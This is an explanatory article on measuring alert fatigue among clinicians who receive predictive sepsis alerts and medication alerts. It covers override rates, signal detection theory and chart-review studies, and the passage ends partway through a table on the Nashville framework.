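# Measuring alert fatigue in clinicians who receive predictive alerts

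## Predictive alerts, overrides and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a loss of engagement with computer alerts that occurs when clinicians receive too many of them, or too many irrelevant ones. It leads clinicians to miss alerts that their patients needed. Researchers have studied it mostly in prescribing software, which warns doctors about drug interactions and patients' allergies. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite override rates of 49 to 96 percent in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*.

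Hospitals now also run models that use the electronic health record to estimate how likely a patient is to fall seriously ill in the coming hours. A predictive alert is the message the record system sends when the estimate passes a set level. Sepsis, an uncontrolled response to infection that damages the organs, is a common target because treatment works better the earlier it starts. Predictive alerts are distinct from bedside monitor alarms. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) treats the two separately because the signals and the expected responses differ.

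Fatigue is usually suspected when staff leave predictive alerts unanswered. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary of October 2026, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of a sepsis model's alerts in 2023. It attributes the figure to fatigue and workflow burden as much as to the model's failings. That may be right, but staff could also have left alerts unacknowledged because they had already examined most of these patients and had nothing to add.

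### From a risk score to a click

Two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego began using a sepsis model called COMPOSER in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model works in enough detail to follow one alert from start to finish.

Every hour the software collects a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medications, other illnesses, age and sex. A neural network uses them to score the patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours, or flags the case as indeterminate if the data look too different from its training examples. The hospital set the threshold so that the model would catch 80 percent of sepsis cases. The software writes the score and the features that drove it into a flowsheet, a running table in the patient's record.

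The alert appears only when a nurse opens the patient's chart. It does not appear if the patient is on comfort care or the team has already started the sepsis bundle, a standard package of tests, fluids and antibiotics. The nurse can choose "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" or "will notify MD immediately". The first answer silences the alert for 8 hours, and either of the others silences it for 12. If the nurse leaves the chart without choosing, the system logs "no acknowledgement".

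Other systems have different steps. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a sepsis system, at a community hospital. TREWS gives physicians a page where they confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information comes in. The logs of such systems can include the following events.

| Logged event | What the entry establishes | What it leaves open |
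|---|---|---|
| Fired | The score passed the threshold and no rule blocked the alert | Whether it reached a screen |
| Shown | The alert appeared on a screen in use | Whether anyone looked at it |
| Opened | Someone clicked through to the details | Whether they read them |
| Acknowledged | Someone clicked to register the alert | Whether they did anything about it |
| Dismissed | Someone closed the alert or marked it as wrong | Whether they had considered the patient |
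| Confirmed | Someone agreed that the patient has the condition | Whether treatment changed |
| Followed by an order | Someone later ordered a test or a drug | Whether the alert prompted the order |

The problem is in the right-hand column, because reading, thinking and walking to the bedside produce no log entries. The clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed stressed how much they learn from seeing and talking to the patient. A physician who gets an alert, examines the patient, rules out sepsis and is then busy elsewhere has responded appropriately, but the log shows no response. The log can also show a response when nothing was done, since "Will notify MD immediately" records only what the nurse intends to do. If she uses the alert's chat function, there is a record of the message. Otherwise, the log is the same whether she speaks to the doctor in person or forgets to.

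Orders help somewhat in interpreting nurses' responses to alerts. Boussina and colleagues modelled the time from arrival to antibiotics. For an 80-year-old man with given scores for other illnesses and organ function, the expected time was 7.7 hours if the nurse had chosen "will notify MD immediately" and 14.5 hours if she had chosen "no infection suspected". The responses were therefore associated with time to antibiotics, but they may not have affected it. Nurses presumably notify doctors about the patients who look sickest, and those patients would get antibiotics sooner anyway.

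The design of an alert affects what is recorded when a clinician does not follow it. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) define an interruptive alert as a pop-up that requires the clinician to act on it or acknowledge it. Even a refusal therefore normally leaves a click. A passive alert, such as a coloured flag beside a name, requires no response, so a clinician who ignores it leaves the same record as one who never saw it.

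COMPOSER falls somewhere in between, since the nurse can leave the pop-up but the system logs her exit. The design affects behaviour as well as the record. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, providers were much more responsive to interruptive reminders than to noninterruptive ones. A comparison of response rates between two hospitals therefore depends partly on how their pop-ups are designed.

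### What counts as an override

An override is any response to an alert in which the clinician does not take the suggested action. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, Ray, Wilson and colleagues count dismissal, nonresponse and limited response as overrides. A dismissal is an explicit override, such as closing the alert or marking it as wrong. An acknowledgement is only a click showing that someone noticed the alert, so a clinician who clicks "acknowledge" and then does nothing has still overridden it.

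The choice between those terms can change a result substantially. About 5.9 percent of COMPOSER alerts ended in "no acknowledgement", which would suggest near-perfect engagement if it were the only measure. In the same set of responses, nurses said they would notify a physician for roughly 55 percent of alerts. If notifying the physician is what the alert suggests, the remaining 45 percent or so were overrides, most of them with a stated reason.

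Most of these terms come from work on medication alerts, which are easier to score than predictive alerts. A medication alert interrupts a prescription, and *On the alert* (Coleman, van der Sijs and colleagues, 2013) describes an override as going ahead without adjusting or cancelling that prescription. A predictive alert does not interrupt a particular order. The team may have taken the suggested action an hour earlier, or a colleague may take it an hour later, so a researcher has to decide which actions count as a response and how long to wait for them.

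This is why it matters whether an alert was needed. A needed alert concerns a patient who requires an action that the team has not yet taken. Every other alert is unneeded, including an accurate one about a patient already on antibiotics. In *Alert to Action*, Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues (2023) describe a sepsis alert at Ochsner Health, a Louisiana hospital network, that leads nurses through three screening questions. Over six months, 237 screens pointed to sepsis, and staff started the treatment protocol in 39, leaving 198 apparent overrides. In 182 of these, the logged reason was that the patient was already receiving appropriate management. Clinicians selected that reason themselves, so some of the 182 entries may be wrong, but a great many would have to be wrong for inattention to be the main explanation.

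Clinicians elsewhere describe the same thing. Khan and Schnipper interviewed fifteen clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and few found that sepsis alerts were accurate or gave them new information. The fifteen volunteered in response to about 444 invitations and are not a representative sample. Clinicians with complaints about pop-ups may have been more willing to talk.

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that fire for patients who have, or go on to have, the predicted condition. It was 20.1 percent in earlier testing of COMPOSER. The measure depends heavily on the time window. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers a widely used commercial model in two county emergency departments. The alert fired in 7,183 visits, and the patient had sepsis in 2,253 of them (31 percent). Within a six-hour window for sepsis, the positive predictive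 value was 7.6 percent. Neither figure measures the share of alerts that were needed, because a patient with sepsis may already be on treatment for it. The median lead time in that study was zero minutes.

### Which alerts to divide by

The override rate is the number of overridden alerts divided by the number shown. Researchers can also use the patient or the clinician as the unit of analysis, and this choice can affect the rate more than the clinicians' behavior does. Suppose two nurses, A and B, look after six patients between them.

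| Patient | Nurse | Times the alert fired | Times overridden | Did the nurse ever act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | A | 1 | 1 | No |
| 5 | B | 10 | 10 | No |
| 6 | B | 2 | 1 | Yes |

The override rate was 75 percent by firing (12 of 16 alerts) and 33 percent by patient (the nurses never acted for 2 of 6). The average across clinicians was 58 percent, since nurse A overrode 25 percent of alerts and nurse B overrode 92 percent.

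The ten alerts for patient 5 are the main reason the rate per firing is so high. With a lockout, a period of silence after each response, the software would have fired only once for that patient. The rate per firing would then drop to 3 of 7, or 43 percent, with no change in how either nurse works, while the rate per patient would stay at 33 percent. None of these figures depends on whether patient 4 or patient 5 needed anything.

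Repeats on this scale occur in practice. In the primary care network that Ancker and colleagues studied, about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders, and nearly a third of the drug alerts, were repeats for the same patient within the same year. In the tobacco study, an alert that a provider postponed would fire again, so one undecided provider could add several firings to the denominator. COMPOSER, which had long lockouts, produced 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. Its rate per firing is hardly comparable to that of a system without lockouts.

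### Fatigue, burden and the two mechanisms

Alert burden is a property of the system, unlike an override, which is a clinician's action. It covers how many alerts the system sends, how often they interrupt, and how much time they take. Khan and Schnipper cite one large academic health system where interruptive inpatient alerts fired 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of clinicians' effort, or roughly five seconds each. Burden can also be estimated without any clinician receiving an alert. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* uses data from 6,929 admissions to estimate alerts per patient-day in paediatric intensive care at every possible threshold.

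Coleman and colleagues describe alert fatigue as the mental state that results when alerts consume too much of a clinician's time and mental energy, and they treat a high override rate as a possible symptom of it. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* likewise distinguishes "alert overload", the burden of unspecific alerts, from the fatigue that can follow.

Researchers have no agreed way of measuring alert fatigue itself, and not all of them distinguish it from alert burden. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* gives a single definition for "alert fatigue or alert burden". If the two are the same, a hospital that halves its alerts has halved fatigue by definition, whether or not any clinician responds better to the alerts that remain. *Simulation-Based Development, Stress Testing, and External Physiological Benchmarking*, which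 tested a warning system for a diabetic emergency on simulated patients, explicitly declines to equate false alerts per patient-day with fatigue.

Ancker and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms by which burden could turn into fatigue. The first is cognitive overload, in which the clinician has too much information at a given moment and too little time to sort relevant alerts from irrelevant ones. If overload is the cause, responses should fall when the workload is heavy, when patients are complicated, and when many of the alerts are uninformative. The remedy is to remove the uninformative alerts or lighten the work. The second is desensitization, a decline in response with repeated exposure. If desensitization is the cause, clinicians should respond most to a new alert soon after its launch and less as time passes, even if their workload never changes. The remedy is to retire old alerts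 or change how they look.

Both can operate at once, and tests of the two have given mixed results. Some authors define the term by one of them. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of alert fatigue as declining responsiveness to a type of alert after repeated exposure to it. Under that definition, a doctor who is overwhelmed in her first week with an alert could not have alert fatigue. The same review suggests that fatigue from one type of alert may spread to others. This matters for predictive alerts because a nurse who sees a sepsis warning only once or twice a month still sees it among all her other pop-ups.

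A decline in responses to an alert does not necessarily indicate fatigue. When four alerts in five concern patients without sepsis, a nurse who responds less often over several months may have become desensitized, or she may have learned fairly accurately how reliable the alert is. Ray and colleagues list distrust, along with overload and desensitization, as a proposed driver of fatigue, but distrusting an unreliable alert can be good judgment.

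They also describe clinicians who consider an alert but misjudge it, which differs from both fatigue and sound judgment. In an outpatient study they discuss, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. They argue that fatigue would tend to produce similar override rates for every type of alert. The uneven pattern suggested instead that clinicians underrated drug-interaction warnings, and that making severe interactions more conspicuous might help more than cutting the number of alerts.

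To show that an unanswered alert reflects fatigue rather than judgment, researchers must first establish that the alert was needed and that the clinician had a real chance to see it. Attributing the missed response to fatigue is also a causal claim, because it implies that the same clinician would have responded if earlier alerts had been fewer or better. Logs don't record what would have happened, so researchers can only approximate it by comparing clinicians, periods or patients that differ in the number of earlier alerts but are otherwise as similar as possible.

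## Why a high override rate can come from good judgment

A clinician who judges every alert correctly will override 90 percent of them if only one in ten calls for action. Another clinician with the same override rate may be neglecting patients who need her.

Let *a* be the share of alerts that are needed, *h* the share of needed alerts that the clinician acts on, and *f* the share of unneeded alerts that she acts on. She overrides 1 − *h* of the needed alerts and 1 − *f* of the unneeded ones. Weighting each group by its size gives:

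override rate = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)

The first term counts the alerts she was wrong to override, and the second counts those she was right to override. When few alerts are needed, the second term makes up nearly all of the total. Alert fatigue should therefore appear in 1 − *h*, the share of needed alerts that she misses.

### Two clinicians with the same override rate

In a set of 1,000 alerts with *a* = 0.10, 100 are needed and 900 are not. The values of *a*, *h* and *f* in this and the other examples are invented for illustration. Clinician A acts on every needed alert and no others (*h* = 1, *f* = 0). Clinician B acts on one in ten of the needed alerts and one in ten of the rest (*h* = *f* = 0.10), as she might if she chose at random.

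| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed alerts acted on | 100 | 10 |
| Needed alerts overridden | 0 | 90 |
| Unneeded alerts acted on | 0 | 90 |
| Unneeded alerts overridden | 900 | 810 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Missed share | 0% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 100% | 90% |

Chart reviewers can report the share of overrides that were appropriate, but that share can be high even when a clinician cannot tell needed alerts from unneeded ones. This is true of Clinician B in the last row, where 810 of her 900 overrides (90 percent) were appropriate. When *h* equals *f*, the overrides are in effect a random sample of all alerts, so the appropriate share is 1 − *a*. If only 2 percent of alerts were needed, 98 percent of randomly chosen overrides would be appropriate. A hospital that finds 90 percent of its overrides appropriate therefore cannot tell whether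 its staff used any judgment unless it also knows how many alerts were needed.

The measure also changes little between the two extremes. A clinician who acted on 50 needed and 50 unneeded alerts would again override 900, and 94 percent of those overrides would be appropriate, even though she would have missed half of the patients who needed her.

Hospitals do not routinely measure *a*, but positive predictive value gives a rough estimate of it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model in four US health systems, with each system's threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. Counting each hospital stay once, the positive predictive value ranged from 13 percent at the University of Michigan to 26 percent at Oregon Health & Science University. If the needed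 alerts were exactly those for patients who developed sepsis, staff who responded perfectly would have overridden 87 percent of alerts at Michigan and 74 percent at Oregon.

Positive predictive value overstates *a* when staff have already recognised the illness. In Oregon, at least a quarter of the correct alerts came no more than a few minutes before clinicians' own first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Positive predictive value can also understate *a*, because the study counted sepsis only if clinicians eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. If clinicians never recognised or treated a patient's sepsis, the alert would count as false and the override as correct.

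The share of alerts that are needed is even smaller if every score above the threshold produces an alert. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the same Epic model at three hospitals around Boston. The positive predictive value was 14.5 percent when they assessed the scores by hospital stay but about 4 percent when they assessed them hour by hour, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The alerts were silent, meaning that the system logged them but did not show them to anyone, so fatigue could not have contributed to the ratio. If only the true alerts were needed, a clinician who saw every alert and judged each one correctly would have overridden about 96 percent of them.

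### A rise with fatigue and a rise without it

Serious fatigue may barely change the override rate. A good but imperfect clinician might have *h* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05. She would override 10 needed and 855 unneeded alerts out of the same 1,000, a rate of 86.5 percent. If she then stops reading half of her alerts, regardless of which patients they concern, and treats the other half as before, both *h* and *f* fall by half, to 0.45 and 0.025.

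| | Reads every alert | Reads half |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 86.5% | 93.25% |
| Missed share | 10% | 55% |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 99% | 94% |

She now misses more than half of the patients who need her, but her override rate has risen by less than seven percentage points. Any definition of alert fatigue should cover this case.

A larger rise can occur without fatigue. If *a* falls from 0.20 to 0.10, a perfect clinician's override rate goes from 80 to 90 percent. A hospital could cause this rise by lowering the alert threshold to catch more cases.

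Better care could also raise the override rate. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* describes how skilled operators prevent more of the events that warnings are meant to detect, so a larger share of the warnings they receive are false. An experiment with a process-control task demonstrated this effect. On a ward, staff might learn to recognise half of their septic patients before the alert fires. If it still fires for those patients, the number of needed alerts falls from 200 in 1,000 to 100, and the override rate rises by ten points.

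The two explanations can produce the same override rate. When the clinician stopped reading half of her alerts, her override rate rose from 86.5 to 93.25 percent. It would have risen by the same amount if she had kept reading every alert and the needed share had dropped from 10 percent to about 2 percent. In that case, her missed share would have stayed at 10 percent.

### When overriding is the right decision

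Clinicians don't know in advance which alerts are needed. They have to act on a probability, and decision theory gives a rule for doing so. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the condition, *B* the benefit of acting on a true case and *C* the cost of acting on a false one. Acting gains *pB* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so the clinician should act when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, attribute the rule to Pauker and Kassirer and write it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the difference treatment makes to the outcome of a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone without it. The two forms are the same when *H* = *C*.

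If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10 percent. If it is 49 times the harm, the threshold is 2 percent. One alert can involve both thresholds, because walking to the bedside takes a few minutes, whereas antibiotics and large volumes of fluid can injure a patient who doesn't need them. A clinician who puts the chance of sepsis at 5 percent should go and look at the patient but not start treatment. If the hospital counts only treatment as a response, it will log an override. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) formalised this intermediate option with two thresholds, one for ordering a test and a higher one for treating without further tests.

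Reasonable people can also have different thresholds. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight to the model for decision-makers who value harms and benefits differently. If one physician gives the harm of unneeded treatment twice the weight that a colleague does, her threshold is 18 percent when his is 10 percent. If both put a patient's risk at 15 percent, he acts on the alert and she overrides it, even though neither is fatigued.

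The probability in the rule is the clinician's own estimate, based on everything she knows. It can differ from the model's score even when that score is correct for the group. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 15 percent risk of sepsis, and 15 develop it. A nurse at the bedside can see which patients are newly confused and which have a racing heart only because they just walked back from the bathroom. Suppose 30 patients look ill to her, of whom 13 develop sepsis (43 percent), and 70 look well, of whom 2 develop it (3 percent). With a threshold of 10 percent, she should act on the alerts for the 30 and override the other 70, although the model put all 100 patients above the threshold.

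Two of those 70 patients will still become septic. A reviewer who knows how their stays ended may count them as missed, which gives a missed share of 2 in 15, or 13 percent. But both overrides were right given the information the clinician had, so a clinician can miss some cases without making an error of judgment.

This defence of the override depends on the clinician having information that the model did not use. If she discounts the alert because the patient's blood pressure is normal, and the model had already used the blood pressure, she has counted the same fact twice. Her estimate of the patient's risk will be too low, however carefully she thought about it.

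The rule describes what a clinician ought to do, but experiments with warnings suggest that people follow it only loosely. In *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001), participants learned to ignore warning cues of low validity and rely on highly valid ones, roughly as the rule recommends. However, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) reports that people made nonoptimal use of a warning system's information whether or not it was valid. Good judgment may therefore explain a high override rate when the needed share is low, but a low needed share does not establish that clinicians were exercising good judgment.

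### Telling alerts apart and being willing to act

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way to separate a clinician's skill from her readiness to respond. Skill here means sensitivity to the difference between needed and unneeded alerts:

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For the clinician with *h* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05, *z*(*h*) is 1.28 and *z*(*f*) is −1.64, so *d′* is about 2.93. Clinician B has a *d′* of zero because her *h* and *f* are equal. For scale, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* used two alarm systems in a task where half of the items were faulty. The system with a *d′* of 2.6 was right 90 percent of the time, and the one with a *d′* of 1.05 was right 70 percent.

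The theory represents general willingness to act separately, as a criterion, which is the level of apparent need above which the clinician responds. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies the idea to family doctors who must decide whether a patient might have cancer. A doctor who raises her criterion refers fewer patients who need it and fewer who don't, even if she can still tell them apart as well as before. *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* makes the same distinction for physicians who keep badly injured patients despite guidelines recommending transfer. Some may not recognize how severe the injuries are, while others recognize it but have a high criterion for transfer. Training in recognition would presumably help only the first group.

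Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a change in either sensitivity or the criterion can lower the detection rate, so the rate alone cannot show which one changed. The override rate is even harder to interpret because it also depends on *a*.

Fatigue might change clinicians' criterion for acting on an alert, or their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell true alerts from false ones. Psychologists have debated a similar question since 1963, using tasks in which people watch for rare signals and detect fewer of them over time. According to Klein and Feltmate (2025) in *The vigilance decrement*, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity in the same year. Observers might also stop attending for part of the time. They would then respond less to both signals and non-signals,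 which Klein and Feltmate note would be hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

When the clinician stops reading half of her alerts, her *d′* falls from 2.93 to 1.83 and she appears more reluctant to act, although she judges the alerts she reads as well as before. A fall in *d′* therefore doesn't show that a clinician has become worse at assessing patients.

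Responses to unneeded alerts can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the clinician had instead read every alert but become more reluctant to act, until she missed the same 55 percent of needed alerts. With *d′* still at 2.93, she would act on about 1 of the 900 unneeded alerts. If she were leaving half the alerts unread, she would act on 22 or 23. The researcher needs these seemingly wasted actions to tell the two cases apart, because she misses the same share of needed alerts in both.

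Hospital data will often be too thin to tell a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that the two become indistinguishable when false alarms are near zero to begin with, because the false-alarm rate has no room to fall. At COMPOSER's rate of about 20 alerts per nurse per year, a year of data would give only about four cases for estimating each nurse's *h*, even if a fifth of the alerts were needed. Researchers would have to pool data from many nurses, which could hide large differences between them. The laboratory findings also may not transfer well, since clinicians meet alerts in the middle of other work rather than while watching a screen for rare signals.

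### What a justified override costs

A high override rate can indicate a problem even when every override is justified. Clinician A makes no mistakes, but she has to override 900 unneeded alerts to find the 100 that matter. Khan and Schnipper cite a health system where each override takes about five seconds on average. At that rate, her 900 overrides take 75 minutes, not counting the time she needs to resume each interrupted task.

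Ancker and colleagues reasoned that repeated alerts add to a clinician's load even if she tends to dismiss them unread, because she still has to clear them. They also cited research from other settings in which false alarms made people less responsive to alarms and sometimes worse at the task the alarm interrupted. Overrides justified today could therefore contribute to fatigue later.

Clinicians may override an alert because it is poorly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that asks physicians to verify a new patient's home medications. It fires if they enter the process by mistake before the pharmacists have finished their part. A suicide-risk alert for nurses relied on diagnoses such as depression from the patient's general problem list instead of the reason for admission. An attentive clinician would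 often have good reason to override either alert. Xie and colleagues list duplicate messages, bad timing and known exceptions among the reasons for overrides. They advise managers to track exposure, response times and patient safety as well as the override rate.

Whether an alert is poor enough to remove depends on the burden and benefit of responding to it. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. That may be acceptable if evaluating an alert means glancing at the chart, but it is much harder to defend if it means doing a blood test. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the number of alerts fell substantially but the positive predictive value remained low, so staff would still have been right to override most of them.

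## Chart review: medication alerts in Boston, Nashville and Seoul

Researchers cannot tell from an override rate which overrides were right, so they also read patients' charts. Most have done this for medication alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found 23 studies of overridden drug alerts, with data from as early as 2000.

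Chart review suits drug alerts because each alert concerns a single prescription. Reviewers can see from a written rule why the alert fired, and from the order record whether the doctor cancelled the drug, changed it or went ahead. They can often look up the deciding fact, such as whether a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy has since taken penicillin without harm.

### How a chart review works

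*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) describes each step of a review at two hospitals in Riyadh. The hospitals' prescribing system produced 4.4 million medication alerts in about two and a half years, and doctors overrode 95.2 percent of them.

The researchers first ran a pilot on 100 randomly chosen alerts, half from inpatients and half from outpatients, and could open the records for 92. They judged 54 of these 92 overrides (59 percent) appropriate. If the true share was close to that, a sample of 307 would estimate it to within about six percentage points.

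The pilot also helped the researchers write their criteria, which list what a reviewer should look up for each type of alert and what would justify an override. They drew on earlier studies and adapted the criteria to local practice. Two reviewers judged each sampled alert independently, then discussed any differences. A third pharmacist was available to settle disputes, but in the pilot the two reviewers resolved them all.

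Reviewers usually report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two reviewers agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each gives each verdict. Two reviewers who each call 90 percent of overrides appropriate would agree on 82 percent of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agreed on 91 percent, kappa would be only 0.5. In Riyadh, kappa was 0.71 for whether the override was appropriate.

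In the main sample, the reviewers judged 244 of 307 overrides (79.5 percent) appropriate. The researchers spread the sample across alert types, so this percentage is not an estimate for the whole hospital. Warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80 percent of all alerts but only 37 of the 307 overrides in the sample. Weighting each type by its number of overrides would raise the figure to about 87 percent.

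That makes the pilot's 59 percent hard to explain. A random sample should have consisted mostly of duplicate-drug alerts, and the main review found that 86.5 percent of overrides of these alerts were appropriate. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so the reviewers may have become more lenient as they settled their criteria.

### The two Boston studies

Nanji and colleagues used the same approach in Boston, first for outpatients (2014) and then for inpatients. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reported that the outpatient study covered 1,718 providers. They received more than 157,000 alerts and overrode 52.6 percent of them. The reviewers examined 600 of these overrides and judged 53 percent appropriate.

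*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. It reports that providers overrode 73.3 percent of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and that about 60 percent of overrides were appropriate. The results differed greatly by alert type.

| Alert type | Outpatients: override rate | Outpatients: share of overrides appropriate | Inpatients: override rate | Inpatients: share of overrides appropriate |
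|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper or preferred drug (formulary) | 85.0% | 57% | – | 82.5% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | – | 26.4% |
| Kidney function (renal) | 78.0% | 12% | – | 2.2% |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 81.9% | 96.5% |
| Interaction between two drug classes | 69.7% | 69% | – | – |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 68.2% | 62.0% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 51.9% | 98.0% |
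| Interaction between a drug and a class | 24.4% | 88% | – | – |

The two headline figures for inpatients have different denominators, so they can't be multiplied to find the share of alerts that doctors wrongly overrode. The 73.3 percent covers only allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Poly and colleagues give an override rate of 46.2 percent for the same study, apparently across all six types. The 60 percent almost certainly covers more than the three main types, since the lowest figure among those three was 62 percent and the other two were above 96. A simple average over all six types gives 61 percent.

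The setting with the higher override rate also depends on which alert types are counted. Across all types, outpatient providers overrode 52.6 percent of alerts and inpatient providers overrode 46.2 percent. For the three main types, the outpatient rate, weighted by how often each type fired, was about 49 percent, and the inpatient rate was 73.3 percent.

The share of overrides that were appropriate differs most for interaction alerts, at 12 percent for outpatients and 62 percent for inpatients. One possible reason is that hospital patients have frequent blood tests, so a doctor who overrides an alert and promises to monitor the patient usually does.

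Reviewers judged 53 percent of the *overrides* appropriate, but Fierce Healthcare wrote that 53 percent of the overridden *alerts* were appropriate. This nearly reverses the meaning, because an override is usually appropriate when the alert was inappropriate. Poly and colleagues make the same mistake in their conclusions.

### Comparing alert types

Ray and colleagues cited the outpatient study, in which override rates ranged from 24 to 85 percent, when they argued that fatigue should make override rates similar across alert types. They identified interaction alerts as having the most inappropriate overrides, although renal alerts were equally bad in Poly and colleagues' table.

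Six of the eight outpatient alert types have override rates between 60 and 85 percent, so the rates are less uneven than the full range implies. Providers overrode renal and allergy alerts at almost the same rate, 78 and 77 percent, even though only 12 percent of the renal overrides were appropriate, compared with 92 percent of the allergy overrides. Clinicians may have stopped paying attention to what the alerts were about, or they may have paid attention but underestimated the risks of failing kidneys.

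Fatigued clinicians may also still override some types of alert more often than others. Suppose half of a hospital's interaction alerts and a tenth of its duplicate-drug alerts are needed. A clinician who acts on 90 percent of needed alerts and 5 percent of unneeded ones would override 52.5 percent of the interaction alerts and 86.5 percent of the duplicate-drug alerts. If she then began overriding half of her alerts without reading them, whatever their type, the rates would rise to 76 and 93 percent. The gap would shrink from 34 points to 17, but a researcher who saw only the later rates would still find them uneven.

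Desensitization could even widen the gap. If doctors tired of one frequent type of alert but still read the rest, only that type's override rate would rise.

Doctors can have similar override rates for every type of alert because they correctly reject poor alerts, so similar rates don't prove fatigue. In a study by Straichman and colleagues, listed by Poly and colleagues, doctors at one hospital overrode between 92 and 96 percent of each type of alert, including those for major interactions. Reviewers judged 84.5 percent of the overrides appropriate. A gap between the rates for different types that narrowed as the number of alerts grew would be better evidence of fatigue than rates from a single period.

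### What the accepted alerts would add

The Boston reviewers judged only overrides. McCoy, Thomas and colleagues note in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* that most studies have the same limitation. The missed share is a proportion of all needed alerts, including those that clinicians acted on, so reviewing overrides alone can give only a lower limit for it.

Let *v* be the override rate and *q* the share of overrides that were appropriate. If every inappropriate override was a needed alert that the clinician missed, then

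missed share ≥ *v*(1 − *q*)/[*v*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *v*)]

The missed share is at this minimum if every accepted alert was needed, and 100 percent if none were. The outpatient figures give the following limits.

| Alert type | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts | Accepted alerts per 100 | Lowest possible missed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renal | 69 | 22 | 76% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 53 | 40 | 57% |
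| Allergy | 6 | 23 | 22% |
| Duplicate drug | 5 | 71 | 7% |

Providers missed at least three-quarters of the renal alerts that needed action, by the reviewers' criteria. They could have missed anywhere from 7 to 100 percent of the duplicate-drug alerts that needed action, even though 82 percent of the overrides were appropriate. Someone would have to review the accepted alerts to narrow that range.

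### Nashville: judging the alert and the response

McCoy, Waitman and colleagues (2011) at Vanderbilt University in Nashville proposed in *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts* that reviewers judge separately whether each alert was appropriate for the patient and whether the clinician responded appropriately.

They tried the framework on alerts about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In *A system to improve medication safety*, McCoy, Peterson and colleagues describe software that monitors patients continuously and interrupts prescribers to varying degrees. According to *Improving prevention, early recognition and management of acute kidney injury*, the alert appears when a patient's creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, changes significantly over 48 hours. It lists any of the patient's drugs that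 can damage the kidneys or need a different dose.

The two verdicts combine into four categories, illustrated here with invented patients.

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| **Appropriate alert** | *Success.* Creatinine has doubled in a patient taking ibuprofen, and the doctor stops the drug. | *Nonadherence.* The doctor leaves the same patient on ibuprofen. |
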